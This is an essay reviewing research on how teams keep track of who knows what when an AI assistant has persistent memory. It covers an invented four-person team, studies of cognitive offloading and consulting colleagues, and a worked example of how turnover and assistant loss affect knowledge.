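Over a long project, someone also has to keep track of where the work stands. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) started from a record of five sessions, totalling 843 conversation turns, in which a founder without technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant. Çögenli worked through the record twice, once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote a paper with each. Both papers were meant to answer how users keep such work continuous when an assistant's memory is limited.

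Both papers shifted focus from whether the assistant could recall the project to whether anyone could use what it recalled. The paper written with Claude centred on "continuity labour", the work it takes to keep the collaboration usable. The paper written with ChatGPT centred on "project state", which was spread over several places, kept changing and was easier to use in some places than in others. An assistant for Ana's team might recall from one conversation that Northside's invoices went out on the first and from another that they went out on the fifth, but somebody would still have to know which decision stands.

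In the original record, the work included restoring continuity and using project material from outside the chat. However, Çögenli assumed in the question that the user sustained the continuity, and the evidence comes from one app project and one researcher. The study makes it plausible that people would still do this work even if an assistant had better recall, but it doesn't measure how much of the work a current memory feature would take over.

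### Giving an answer or a name

If Ana asks a shared assistant whether Northside's invoices can go out on the first, it could correctly reply that they go out on the fifth, and she might stop there. The team came up with the solution of estimated invoices only because Ana spoke to Chen and Dana, and no memory could have contained that solution beforehand.

An assistant can have an excellent store of facts and still be poor at identifying who knows what. Referring Ana to a colleague is the better reply when the relevant entry is old or missing, or when she needs someone's judgement or permission. To do this, the assistant needs a directory of who knows what and some way to tell when its own entries are not enough.

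Teams could write the directory themselves, but Sundaresan notes that expertise lists go out of date and people quietly stop using them. He sees an advantage in AI memory because it picks up traces of what people know as they work, so nobody has to maintain a list. Its accuracy would depend on how well language models can judge expertise from what people write.

Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested whether AI models can infer what people know from 27,188 Slack messages, written by 43 people at one company over seven and a half years. From the messages, seven models listed terms that each person seemed to know, such as technologies and methods, and estimated whether the person knew them. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100. When the estimates were converted to the same scale, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off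 by an average of 21 points. The two Claude models were off by 27 and 28 points, and the three GPT models by about 33.

These are large errors. If the self-ratings had been spread evenly over the scale, a program that answered 50 every time would have been off by 25 points on average. The models did worse on people who had written very little, but their errors were about as large for heavy users of Slack as for moderate ones. Watanabe and Ishimaru point out that many messages are thanks, small talk or scheduling, and that people know things they rarely mention in chat.

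The test could make the models look better or worse than they are. People's ratings of themselves may be wrong, and they rated only terms that the models had found, so a model wasn't penalized for expertise it missed altogether. But a team doesn't need exact scores. A model that rates everyone 20 points too low can still rank Chen above Ben on data, and the study didn't examine whether the models would have picked the right person to ask. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may draw better conclusions from the same messages, but they can't find information that nobody wrote down.

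Researchers have also tested whether models can name experts from public knowledge. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) asked 22 models to recommend physicists, twice a day for 31 days, and checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records. The models were better at naming real physicists than at naming ones who met the request's criteria, such as a particular field, decade or career stage. Web search didn't reduce the accuracy of two Gemini models and sometimes improved it slightly, but it made their lists less diverse. An earlier audit with the same main title, by Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), found the same weakness with specific requests, along with a preference for senior and highly cited scientists.

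A team of four has no citation counts, but an assistant that infers expertise from messages could similarly mistake whoever writes the most for the expert. If Ben posts about every small repair and Chen fixes imports without comment, the assistant may take Ben for the data expert. People make this error too. It would be safer for the team to tell the assistant that Chen handles data, and to have it treat anything it infers as a guess.

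### Member or filing cabinet?

In Wegner's theory, a filing cabinet would be external storage, like a notebook, while a colleague takes part in exchanging information. Researchers disagree about which category an assistant belongs in.

Hopf and colleagues argue that people treat an intelligent agent as a shared external store when it can't handle the whole of a complex task, and as an active part of the team's transactive memory when it does the task as well as a person or better. The assistant MAX held nearly all the conversations with the young patients. Only 74 of the 15,152 conversational turns were between patients and health professionals. But the professionals judged videos of the children's inhaling technique themselves, using the app to look up criteria and keep notes.

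This fits the theory, which is expected because the researchers developed the theory from this case. The count of turns is also weaker evidence than it appears, since the designers built MAX to do most of the talking. Skill also seems to be the wrong condition for being part of a group's memory. Ana is worse than Chen at everything to do with data, but for a few minutes she was the only person on the team who knew what Northside had written about its records. She was part of the system because she knew something the others didn't and sent it to the right person.

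Hopf and colleagues define an intelligent agent as one that has skill, learns from data, acts on its own and fits into people's everyday surroundings. But little of their evidence is about knowing who knows what. They coded 1,813 passages from interviews, reports and other material, and only two of the codes were for metamemory. They leave the question of whether an agent can have metamemory to future research.

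On the other side, *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, treats AI as an alternative source of expertise and excludes it from the credibility dimension. Credibility, on this view, is a judgement people make about their human teammates, and trust in an AI needs its own measure. This is partly a matter of definition, since no assistant could have credibility in this sense, however well it kept the group's directory. The distinction is still useful, because a survey that mixes the two kinds of trust could make a team look healthy when its members trust the software but have stopped trusting one another.

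Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, is more cautious than either side and considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI can develop a transactive memory system at all. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, avoid the choice by placing AI systems on a scale from tool to teammate, according to how far they adapt and act on their own. They would have AI keep track of who knows what and bring up relevant knowledge, while people check its sources and interpret unusual cases. They add that calling an AI a teammate doesn't imply human-like agency, and that people must remain responsible for important decisions. Their paper is a proposal and reports no new experiment.

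Much of the disagreement comes from treating the work an assistant does and its standing in the group as one question. A team can observe the work by checking whether new information reaches the assistant, whether its record of people's roles changes when the roles do, and whether it sends questions to the right colleague. An assistant that only returns stored facts is a searchable archive, but one that tells Ana to ask Ben, because he took over the imports from Chen in May, is doing part of what a member does.

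The assistant can help the group know who knows what without having a member's standing. When Chen gives a wrong answer about data, the others can ask him what happened and expect him to be more careful, and he can admit that he no longer follows the subject. When the assistant names the wrong person, one of the four has to notice the mistake and correct the entry.

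## Do people come to rely on the assistant instead of on one another?

Someone has to still know the right answer to notice such a mistake. If Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana get used to asking the assistant, they could gradually lose the knowledge needed to correct it. This involves three changes with separate causes, and evidence for one needn't be evidence for the others, though warnings about dependence on AI tend to treat them as one process.

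People may remember less themselves. Suppose Ana hears that Northside's records are complete on the third, sees the assistant save a note about it, and makes no effort to remember the date. This is cognitive offloading, the use of something outside one's head to reduce what one has to remember or work out. A researcher could detect it by testing Ana's knowledge while the assistant is unavailable and comparing her results with those of people who did the same work with the assistant's memory switched off.

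People may also ask their colleagues less. The assistant answers at once, and Ana doesn't have to interrupt Chen or admit that she has forgotten what he told her last month. To detect this change, researchers would have to count the questions members ask one another before the team gets the assistant and for some months afterwards, and ideally do the same in a similar team without one.

If members ask the assistant instead of one another, their directories of who knows what may go out of date, because the questions they asked one another kept those directories current. When Ana asked Chen about the invoice date, she updated her directory, and Chen learned that Northside wanted the date moved. If the assistant had given Ana the reason, she and Chen would have learned nothing about each other. A group can detect this problem by asking each member whom they would go to for a given subject and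 comparing the answers with who handles it now.

These changes can occur separately. Ana might forget every date the assistant has saved and still talk to Chen all day. Or the four might ask one another half as many questions but still keep excellent directories of who knows what, because they eat lunch together.

### Forgetting what the computer has saved

The best-known evidence about retention is older than today's assistants. In 2011 Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments in *Science* and argued that people had begun to use the internet as a partner in transactive memory.

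In the first experiment, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to show whether a word on the screen was red or blue. A word already on someone's mind distracts them from its colour, so a slow response to "Google" would suggest the person was thinking about the internet. After the hard questions, participants took 712 milliseconds on average to respond to computer words and 591 to other words.

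In the second experiment, participants read 40 trivia statements and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased later recalled about 30% of them, compared with about 20% for those who expected them to be saved. Asking participants to try to remember the statements made no significant difference.

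In the third experiment, each participant typed statements that the computer appeared either to save or to erase. They recognised the exact wording of the erased statements more accurately (93%) than that of the saved ones (85% to 88%). They were better at remembering that a statement had been saved than that it had been erased, but they could rarely name the folder it was in.

The fourth experiment compared memory for the statements with memory for their location. Participants recalled the right folder for 49% of the statements but only 23% of the statements themselves. This resembles using a directory, but the researchers acknowledged that the comparison was uneven. Participants got a hint when they had to name a folder but not when they had to recall a statement, and there were far fewer folders than statements to remember.

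Only the first experiment has a well-known failed replication, which Hesselmann (2020) recounts in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*. Camerer and colleagues included it in a 2018 project that repeated 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They tested 234 people and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that their version differed from hers in important ways. Her participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each word, but the replication used one number for a whole block. The replication also showed words repeatedly, and its computer terms dated from 2006, when she ran the original.

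Hesselmann then ran a German version that addressed these objections. After hard questions, the 89 people he analysed took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to neutral ones. Overall, his data were about five times more likely if the predicted effect didn't exist than if it did. A weakness of his study is that he tested 117 people but excluded those over 44, which he hadn't planned to do.

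These failed replications make it doubtful that a hard question automatically brings the internet to mind. Neither tested the finding that people forget what they expect a computer to keep, so they are not evidence against it. Later experiments did reproduce the better memory for erased material when a practice round had shown participants that saving was reliable, but not when it had shown that saving was unreliable. Offloading can also help people learn other material. In separate experiments, saving one file before studying a second improved people's memory of the second, if they could trust the saving process.

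*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, does not settle how large the effect is. It used Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large. The average was 0.73 for studies classed under cognitive load and 0.91 for people's confidence in their own thinking and memory. For studies classed under cognitive measurement, it was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.28, so the true average could be zero.

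The review combines very different studies. One compared reading on paper with reading on a screen, and another tested smartphone memory training for older adults. Its averages are therefore a poor guide to how much Ana will forget about Northside.

The result on confidence may matter more for a group. Gong and Yang suggest that people who search the internet can lose track of which knowledge is in their own heads and which is online. This would be an error of metamemory. If Ana has looked up Northside's billing arrangements ten times, she may feel that she knows them, and tell Dana so, when she only knows how to find them.

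### From saved files to an assistant's memory

In the experiments on saving, participants forgot information because they believed the computer would keep it, whether or not it did. An assistant with persistent memory gives people good reason to believe the same. But some assistants don't show every entry they save, so Ana could let herself forget a fact that she wrongly believes the assistant has, and the group would lose it.

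Retrieval matters as well as saving. Storm, a psychologist whose work UC Santa Cruz describes, argues that people who get used to Google retrieve information from their own memory less often and so miss a chance to learn. On this account, Ana could forget a date she now knows, the third of the month, if the assistant fills it in on every letter, because she may never have to recall it again.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. One person said they used to explore all of a new tool's settings and could recall them instantly when talking with teammates, but now had to ask AI. Another said that someone who fixes a difficult fault by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out not to be needed, and that less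 of this incidental learning happened when Claude went straight to the problem.

Other employees weren't worried. One said that testing ideas faster had accelerated their learning, and another said they had lost only less important skills, such as making charts. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. These are people's impressions of their own abilities, and Anthropic didn't test what they remembered. The study also looked at the use of Claude in general, so it can't separate the effect of Claude's memory from the effect of having a capable assistant.

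### More consultation in one survey

*When AI Joins the Team!*, published in August 2026, found that software professionals who worked better with AI also consulted their colleagues more. One might expect the reverse if assistants were replacing colleagues as a source of answers. The researchers surveyed 152 professionals in 28 countries, all of whom used AI for at least about half of their work, and asked how often they shared knowledge with teammates, worked with people from other backgrounds and requested technical help. Developers who scored one standard deviation higher on what the researchers call AI adoption scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on this kind of consultation.

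The first of these measures, misleadingly named "AI adoption", covered developers' judgment about using AI, such as whether they knew which tasks to give it and where their own expertise went further. Someone could use AI all day and score low, so the result doesn't mean that people who use AI more talk to their colleagues more. The survey also can't compare users with non-users, because every respondent used AI regularly.

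A plausible explanation is that developers who know what AI is bad at also know which questions to save for a person. One respondent said that their questions to colleagues had become more specific because AI answered the general ones. Someone on Ana's team, for example, would ask the assistant how billing software usually handles late records, and ask Chen why Northside's records are late.

But there are other possible explanations for these figures. People who often talk to their colleagues may learn from them where AI goes wrong, in which case consultation leads to discernment. Experience may make senior staff good at both, and a friendly, well-run team may encourage both. The researchers mention reverse causation and unmeasured influences such as seniority and communication culture, and call for studies that follow teams over time. Each person also reported both measures in the same questionnaire,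 so people who take a generous view of their own working habits may have given high answers throughout.

A survey of people's current habits, however accurate, can't show whether those habits have changed. Suppose Ana used to ask her colleagues 20 questions a week and now asks 12, while Ben has gone from six to four. If Ana is also the more discerning user of AI, the survey would link discernment with asking colleagues more questions, even though both Ana and Ben ask fewer than they used to.

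The measures also had weaknesses. Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient, was only about .40 for the three questions on consultation, compared with above .80 for Lewis's survey of human teams. The researchers argue that alpha underestimates the reliability of short scales, and they rely on a different coefficient, which was just above the usual minimum of .70. Discernment also explained only about 6% of the differences in consultation, leaving most of them unexplained.

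The survey found no significant link between working well with AI and how often people communicated to coordinate, such as by sharing information or attending meetings. But respondents who coordinated well with AI reported less fragmented communication in their teams. Some said they used AI to summarise meetings and document decisions, which could explain how communication improved without becoming more frequent.

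### Fewer questions in other accounts

Some respondents' comments differed from the survey's overall result. One said that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate", and others also thought AI had made people talk less. The researchers say these respondents were a minority and argue that individual experiences needn't match the pattern across the whole sample. That is true, but the comments describe a change, which the statistical model didn't measure, so its results don't disprove them.

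Many of Anthropic's interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague. One estimated that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, though they still went to people for the remaining 20%, which was crucial. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought the junior staff got better answers and learned faster. About half reported no change in how their team collaborated.

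Another employee said that 80% to 90% of their questions now went to Claude, and that they asked far more questions than before. We can't tell from this whether they asked colleagues less. If all their questions used to go to colleagues and 10% to 20% still do, colleagues get fewer than before unless the total has grown at least five- to tenfold.

Anthropic's staff are also unusual because they work for the company that makes Claude and had early access to its tools. Their answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, which probably favoured those with strong opinions. The study is therefore weak evidence about how most offices work. It is better evidence that heavy users can come to rely on the assistant instead of colleagues, because people described specific colleagues and habits, and some regretted the change.

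Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* lists "ask Claude, not the author" among the norms that the company's Claude Code team rewrote. This may save everyone time when the question is about what some code does. But the code's author may also know why the team rejected a simpler version, and a colleague who never asks might not find out that there was one.

The survey and interview findings can both be right. People may take most routine questions to AI, while the more discerning among them still consult colleagues more than others do. The total number of conversations between colleagues could fall while the remaining ones become more useful.

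Persistent memory could shift some questions from colleagues to the assistant. One Anthropic engineer often did tasks personally because Claude lacked the engineer's knowledge of the team's code, and explaining it would have taken too long. Another still took a fifth of their questions to colleagues. A shared memory is supposed to hold this kind of local knowledge. If the assistant can explain Northside's invoice date as readily as it can explain how invoices work, Ana has one less reason to go to Chen. Evidence from assistants that lacked such knowledge may therefore understate how much an assistant can replace colleagues as a source of answers.

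### What a colleague learns from being asked

Neither the survey of developers nor Anthropic's study checked whether people's beliefs about what their colleagues know are correct, so none of this directly shows that directories get worse. The argument that they do rests on the theory and on earlier research on human groups, in which people learned who knew what mainly by talking about it.

*When AI Joins the Team!* offers some indirect support. Developers who consulted colleagues more reported less fragmentation, the paper's term for knowledge that stays with a few people or inside one subgroup. The paper describes discerning use of AI as related to less fragmentation through more consultation, but this complete chain was not statistically significant, and the data support its individual links better.

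Someone who answers a colleague's questions gets an idea of what that colleague understands and is working on. When a junior developer asks an assistant instead of a senior colleague, the answer may be better, but the senior doesn't find out what the junior has learned. Six months later, the senior may give someone else a task that the junior can now do. Managers could overlook this loss for a long time, because the junior's questions still get answered.

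One survey respondent recalled that junior and senior staff used to discuss technical questions directly, but that people now tended to consult AI. The researchers warn that undocumented knowledge could end up in private AI histories. Giving each user a separate persistent memory makes this more likely. Ana's assistant may store many details of how she handles Northside while Ben still thinks of her as the person who answers the phone.

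Fewer questions needn't have this effect if the directory is updated some other way. In the radio experiments, a written list of members' skills partly substituted for conversation. The developer survey paper suggests that an AI tool could show, next to its own answer, which colleague has worked on the same file or problem, and could prompt people to share useful solutions with the team. An answer that named Chen as its source would keep Ana's directory current, but Chen wouldn't learn about Northside's request unless the assistant or Ana told him.

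### Better answers from each person, less variety in the group

How people use an assistant may matter more than how often they use it. In October 2026, *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* reported a survey of 645 college students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. Akgun and Toker asked about students' confidence, their practical experience with generative AI, and what they did with its output. Experience was linked to critical thinking only through two habits: dividing and coordinating work with the tool, and reworking its output instead of accepting it unchanged. The pattern was largely the same in both countries, with two exceptions.

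The outcome measure was a single yes-or-no question about whether the student had ever thought critically while using AI on the task, for example by assessing the quality of its output. A student could answer yes after checking one fact or checking everything. The researchers surveyed each student only once, so the study can't show that the two habits cause critical thinking. Reworking an answer is also so close to evaluating it that a link between them is unsurprising. The evidence covers only a student's use of the tool, so it leaves open whether a student who thinks hard about the tool's output also talks to classmates.

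Akgun and Toker also describe a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. People who were confident in the AI's ability reported less critical thinking, while people who were confident in their own ability, or in their ability to judge the AI's output, reported more. This fits the finding about discerning developers. It also suggests a problem for persistent memory, since users whose assistant correctly remembers their projects may also trust it on questions where its memory doesn't help.

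AI can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Akgun and Toker summarise, writers who received story ideas from AI wrote more creative stories. But their stories were also more like the AI's suggestions, so as a group they produced a narrower range.

Fügener and colleagues described a similar trade-off in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (2021), before the current assistants existed. In their experiments, advice from an AI system made people individually more accurate but reduced "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. In their simulation, based on the experimental data, groups of people who worked with AI were far less effective than groups without it, because combining people's answers helps much less when the answers have become more alike. The researchers suggested personalising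 the advice to preserve some of the differences.

A transactive memory system depends on such differences, so this is a risk to specialization as well as to memory. The risk may depend on how the assistant's memory is designed. An assistant that draws on one shared memory is likely to give Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana much the same account of Northside, while separate memories could keep their accounts, and any mistakes in them, separate. The older results make this worth testing, but they come from single tasks such as writing a story, and a team with four different jobs has other reasons to keep its knowledge divided.

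### When does reliance do harm?

An obvious reply to these worries is that relying on others is how a transactive memory system works. Ana forwarded Northside's message to Chen and forgot it, which is a success in Wegner's theory. If it was fine for her to forget the date because Chen would remember it, it also seems fine to forget it because the assistant would.

The reply is right that forgetting is not harmful in itself. If a test found that Ana remembered less with the assistant's memory on, that would not by itself show that she or her team was worse off. Reliance becomes harmful when the source is wrong, when nobody can check it, or when it may disappear and leave the group with no other way to get the knowledge. Relying on Chen carries the same risks, since he can be out of date, hard to question, or gone.

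A source's error does little harm if somebody catches it. Suppose the assistant relies on an old entry and tells Ben that Northside's records are complete on the third, but the clinic has since moved the date to the sixth. Ana corrects him if she remembers the change, but if she has left all such dates to the assistant, Ben sends out invoices with appointments missing. When experimenters secretly altered information that people had stored externally, the people often failed to notice and came to remember the false version.

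To check the assistant's answers, someone must therefore still know enough to recognise a bad one, or be able to go back to the evidence, such as Northside's original message. Anthropic calls the first part of this problem the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude's code, but relying heavily on Claude may weaken those skills. One employee worried less about being unable to work without AI than about being unable to use it safely. A senior engineer felt fairly secure because they had learned to program before AI and usually knew what a correct answer should look like, but thought that someone starting out would need deliberate effort to learn this.

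The three changes make these conditions more likely. A member who retains less is less able to spot an error alone. If members also ask one another less, the error is less likely to come up in conversation. If their directories are out of date, someone who becomes suspicious may take the question to the wrong person. A team can tolerate one of these changes much more easily than all three. For example, Ana can safely forget how the data import works if she talks to Chen every week, or rarely talk to Chen if she has a link to the document he maintains.

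A source may also disappear while it is still accurate. A company can withdraw a feature, an administrator can close an account, and an employee can resign. How much the team loses depends on whether the same knowledge exists elsewhere and whether anyone remembers where.

Whether it is reasonable to rely on the assistant also depends on what the knowledge is for. The team could leave the layout of its letters to the assistant, because anybody can see a mistake and redo the layout in an hour. Relying on it to know what Northside's contract allows is riskier. If Dana stops reading contracts because the assistant summarises them, and the others stop asking her about them, the team may get correct answers for a year but have nobody who would recognise a wrong one.

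## What is lost when a person leaves, and when the assistant does?

Suppose Chen resigns. The team loses anything he knew about the clinics' data and never passed on. It also loses his own directory, including his knowledge of who can change what in the billing software. The others' directories become wrong, because they still list Chen as the person to ask. The team's habits may survive his departure. Ana has forwarded messages about data to Chen for years without thinking about it, and she may start forwarding them to whoever gets his job.

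A team can replace the facts a departing member knew and still work badly. *The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016) cites Wegner's 1987 suggestion that people find separation from a spouse disorienting partly because they lose access to a shared memory. If one spouse kept track of when the insurance was due, the other has to find out the date and also stop assuming that somebody else is tracking it.

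Missing facts are the easiest loss to notice. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, six of ten participants described losing knowledge of past failures because developers kept joining and leaving. One asked how anyone could train a team that changes every six months. Another said senior engineers had too little time to write down what they knew, and that written lessons were hard to find.

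### One newcomer among old colleagues

In the laboratory, researchers can give a newcomer the same training as the person who left, which makes it easier to see what else the group has lost. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, found that groups with one replaced member performed worse than groups that had stayed together. They also performed worse than groups whose members were all new to one another, even though their remaining members had worked together before.

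According to Kush, the researchers' explanation was that the remaining members kept their old division of work and expected the newcomer to do whatever the previous person had done. Members of a wholly new group had no old division to fall back on, so they had to find out what each of them could do. When the researchers told participants to consider the knowledge they had lost, the participants involved the newcomer more, and replacing a member no longer harmed performance. Thinking about the loss couldn't restore the missing knowledge, so most of the harm must have come from how the group used its outdated directory.

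If nobody replaces the person who left, a good directory seems to help. Siegel Christian and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the benefits and boundaries of transactive memory systems*, studied 78 four-member teams in a command-and-control simulation. After losing a member, teams with stronger transactive memory systems performed better, but the advantage shrank when the missing person had been critical, because the team then had more trouble making a new plan. A directory can show a team which knowledge it has lost and who might cover for it, but it helps much less if nobody can.

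*Adaptive Team Performance* (Bedwell, 2019) compared replacing a team member with losing one. Sixty student teams worked through a simulated emergency waiting room in two parts and sorted the patients by urgency after each. Unchanged teams of three improved by an average of 1.87 points from the first part to the second. Teams that swapped one member for an experienced person from another team improved by only 0.13. Teams that shrank from three to two improved by 1.40 and did no worse than unchanged pairs, which improved by 0.67.

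These results suggest that integrating a newcomer can be harder for a team than managing without a colleague, but the evidence is weak. Each condition had only 15 teams, and the paper reports the p-value for the harm from replacement as 0.04 in the text and 0.09 in a table. Bedwell also measured shared mental models, so the study can't show what happened to members' knowledge of who knew what.

In his own experiment, Kush had 68 groups of three build an electrical circuit, and in half the conditions he replaced one member before the final attempt. Turnover had no overall effect on errors or on the strength of the transactive memory system. It did hurt groups with weak systems, unless someone reported having changed roles. Kush had expected it to hurt groups with strong systems more. The newcomers had practised the same circuit alone, so they probably brought most of what the leavers knew.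 The groups chose whether to change roles, so the experiment can't show that changing roles helped them.

### Groups with a hub

Who can talk to whom also seems to affect how well a group integrates a newcomer. In *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) assigned each of 109 four-person groups to one of two communication networks. In all-channel groups, every member could send instant messages to every other member. In hub-and-spoke groups, three members could message only the fourth, the hub, who could message all three.

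The groups used an unfamiliar graphical tool to build a program that sorted news items by date, removed duplicates and let a user search by keyword. The researchers gave each member information about a component that the others knew less about, but didn't tell them that their information differed. After a 30-minute practice task, the researchers replaced one member in each of 67 groups, at random and without warning. The newcomer got the same training, special information and place in the network as the person they replaced, but had missed the practice. The groups then had 30 minutes to write the program and, in most cases, five minutes to propose new features for it. At the end they filled in Lewis's survey, which is scored from 15 to 75.

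| Network and membership | Transactive memory score | Errors, compared with stable all-channel groups | New features, compared with stable all-channel groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-channel, stable | 55.1 | – | – |
| All-channel, one member replaced | 52.4 | 0.72 more | 1.28 fewer |
| Hub-and-spoke, stable | 50.9 | 0.67 more | 1.76 fewer |
| Hub-and-spoke, one member replaced | 52.9 | 0.92 fewer | 0.40 fewer |

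Turnover was associated with worse results in all-channel groups and better results in hub-and-spoke groups, a difference that was statistically significant for all three measures. Hub-and-spoke groups made about 1.6 fewer errors and proposed about 1.4 more features with a newcomer than without one, based on adding up the coefficients in the researchers' regressions. The harm to all-channel groups, taken alone, is less certain because none of the three regression estimates for it reached the usual 5% significance threshold.

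Argote and colleagues argue that all-channel groups adapt their way of working to their particular members, so a newcomer can't easily see how the group works. In a hub-and-spoke group, they say, anyone can see this because everything goes through one person. The messages group members sent fit this account. In one all-channel group, an old member told another that the newcomer was doing things at random. In a hub-and-spoke group that had lost its hub, the others explained to the newcomer that the newcomer's job was to pass messages between them.

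Hub-and-spoke groups also exchanged more messages per available path, which partly explained their stronger transactive memory after turnover. But a hub-and-spoke group has three paths and an all-channel group has six, so a hub-and-spoke group could exchange more messages per path while sending fewer in total.

It made no detectable difference whether a group lost its hub or another member. Groups that lost their hub averaged 1.22 errors, 4.52 proposed new features and a transactive memory score of 52.2. Groups that lost another member averaged 1.23 errors, 5.00 features and a score of 53.6. Argote and colleagues warn against applying this result to workplaces, where the hub often holds that position because of experience or skill. In the experiment, the hub was chosen at random, and the replacement received the same special information.

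### Is a shared assistant a hub?

Like a hub, a shared assistant can give people one place to look. If everyone on Ana's team records decisions in the same memory and looks for them there, a newcomer can learn on the first morning where to ask, without having to work out that questions about invoice dates go to Ben first and then to Chen.

The comparison between the human hub and an assistant also fails in other ways. The hub had to write to the other members to get what they knew, and these exchanges seem to have drawn the newcomer into the group. An assistant can answer from its memory without contacting anyone. Members can also still talk to one another when they have an assistant, so a team could keep the all-channel network and add a common place to look things up, a combination that no group in the experiment had.

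The lack of harm from replacing the hub is even less reassuring about replacing an assistant, because the human hub took away only about half an hour of practice. A shared assistant may hold two years of decisions that the people around it may no longer remember. The experiment also suggests that sending every question through an assistant could weaken a team's transactive memory even when nobody leaves, since the stable hub-and-spoke groups had the lowest transactive memory scores of all.

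### Counting the loss in an invented team

An assistant can make a team safer or more fragile, depending on what people go on remembering. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the company depends on 12 facts, and Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana each know three that nobody else knows. Each of them has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The shared assistant has a 5% chance of disappearing with its memory, and these events are independent.

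Without an assistant, the team loses each fact with a probability of 20%, so the expected loss over the year is:

12 × 0.20 = 2.4 facts

The worst single departure costs three facts, whoever leaves.

Now suppose the assistant also records eight of the facts, two from each person, and everyone still remembers them. The team loses one of those eight only if both the person and the assistant go, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The other four facts are as exposed as before:

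(4 × 0.20) + (8 × 0.01) = 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88 facts

A departing colleague now costs the team one fact, and losing the assistant costs it none.

If people then forget the eight recorded facts because the assistant has them, those facts depend on the assistant alone:

(4 × 0.20) + (8 × 0.05) = 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 facts

| Case | Expected loss in a year | Worst single departure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No assistant | 2.4 facts | 3 facts (any person) |
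| (b) The assistant records eight facts and people remember them | 0.88 facts | 1 fact (any person) |
| (c) The assistant records eight facts and people forget them | 1.2 facts | 8 facts (the assistant) |

Case (c) halves the expected loss compared with having no assistant, but it makes very large losses more likely. Without an assistant, the team loses eight or more facts in a year only if at least three of the four people leave, which has a probability of (4 × 0.2³ × 0.8) + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%. In case (c), the team loses at least eight whenever the assistant disappears, so the probability is 5%.

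The benefit in case (b) also assumes independence. If each person has a separate memory and the company deletes it when they leave, the team loses Chen's two recorded facts when Chen leaves. The expected loss returns to 2.4 facts and the loss from the worst departure to three, the same as with no assistant. Who may keep or delete a leaver's entries can therefore matter more than how many entries the assistant saved.

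Real teams also relearn things, hire replacements and find that some of what they lost was out of date. Anderson and Lewis (2005), in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, simulated groups with turnover, learning and ageing knowledge. One implication was that building a transactive memory system can make members so specialized that the group becomes less productive later. In the example, this would mean giving Chen a fourth and fifth fact because he is good with data, so the group would lose more if he left.

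The table also counts only facts that nobody on the team has any more. Suppose all four people still remember their own three facts, but only the assistant has the directory. If the assistant disappears, the team loses none of the 12 facts, but Ana can go straight to only her own three. For any other fact, if she asks her three colleagues one at a time in random order, she will need two attempts on average to reach the right one ((1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2), instead of one with a good directory.

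An extra question is a small nuisance in a team of four. In a company of 100 people, where each of her 99 colleagues is equally likely to know the answer, Ana would have to ask 50 people on average. She could message everybody at once, but this works only if she knows there is something to ask about. If the assistant also held the only copy of eight facts, as in case (c), the team would lose those eight and have to find out who knows the other four.

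### The leaver's entries and the new person

When Chen leaves, only some of the shared memory entries that mention him become wrong immediately. "Chen looks after clinic data" is wrong from his last day, so the team should mark it as superseded. "Chen confirmed in March that Northside's records are complete on the third" may be right for years, but Ana can no longer check it with him. The team should keep his name in that entry as part of the provenance and add somebody who can answer questions now.

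It would be better for the team to ask what Chen's successor knows before replacing his name with hers throughout the memory. Suppose the successor, Elif, knows a lot about contracts but has never repaired a data import. An assistant whose memory contains "Elif looks after clinic data" would send her every question that used to go to Chen. The groups in the 2007 experiment made this mistake, and the assistant would repeat it on every request. The team should also ask whether Ben, who has repaired an import before, should take over that part.

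A newcomer could learn a lot from a memory that includes reasons. Sundaresan gives the example of Alice, who is working on a login problem. Her assistant finds the reasoning that her colleague Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier, and names him as the source. Similarly, Elif could learn why Northside's invoices go out on the fifth without having to guess that there was a reason. If Bob has left, though, Alice would know the source but couldn't ask him about it. Somebody would also have to keep Bob's entries available, because Hivemind keeps each person's entries in that person's own memory.

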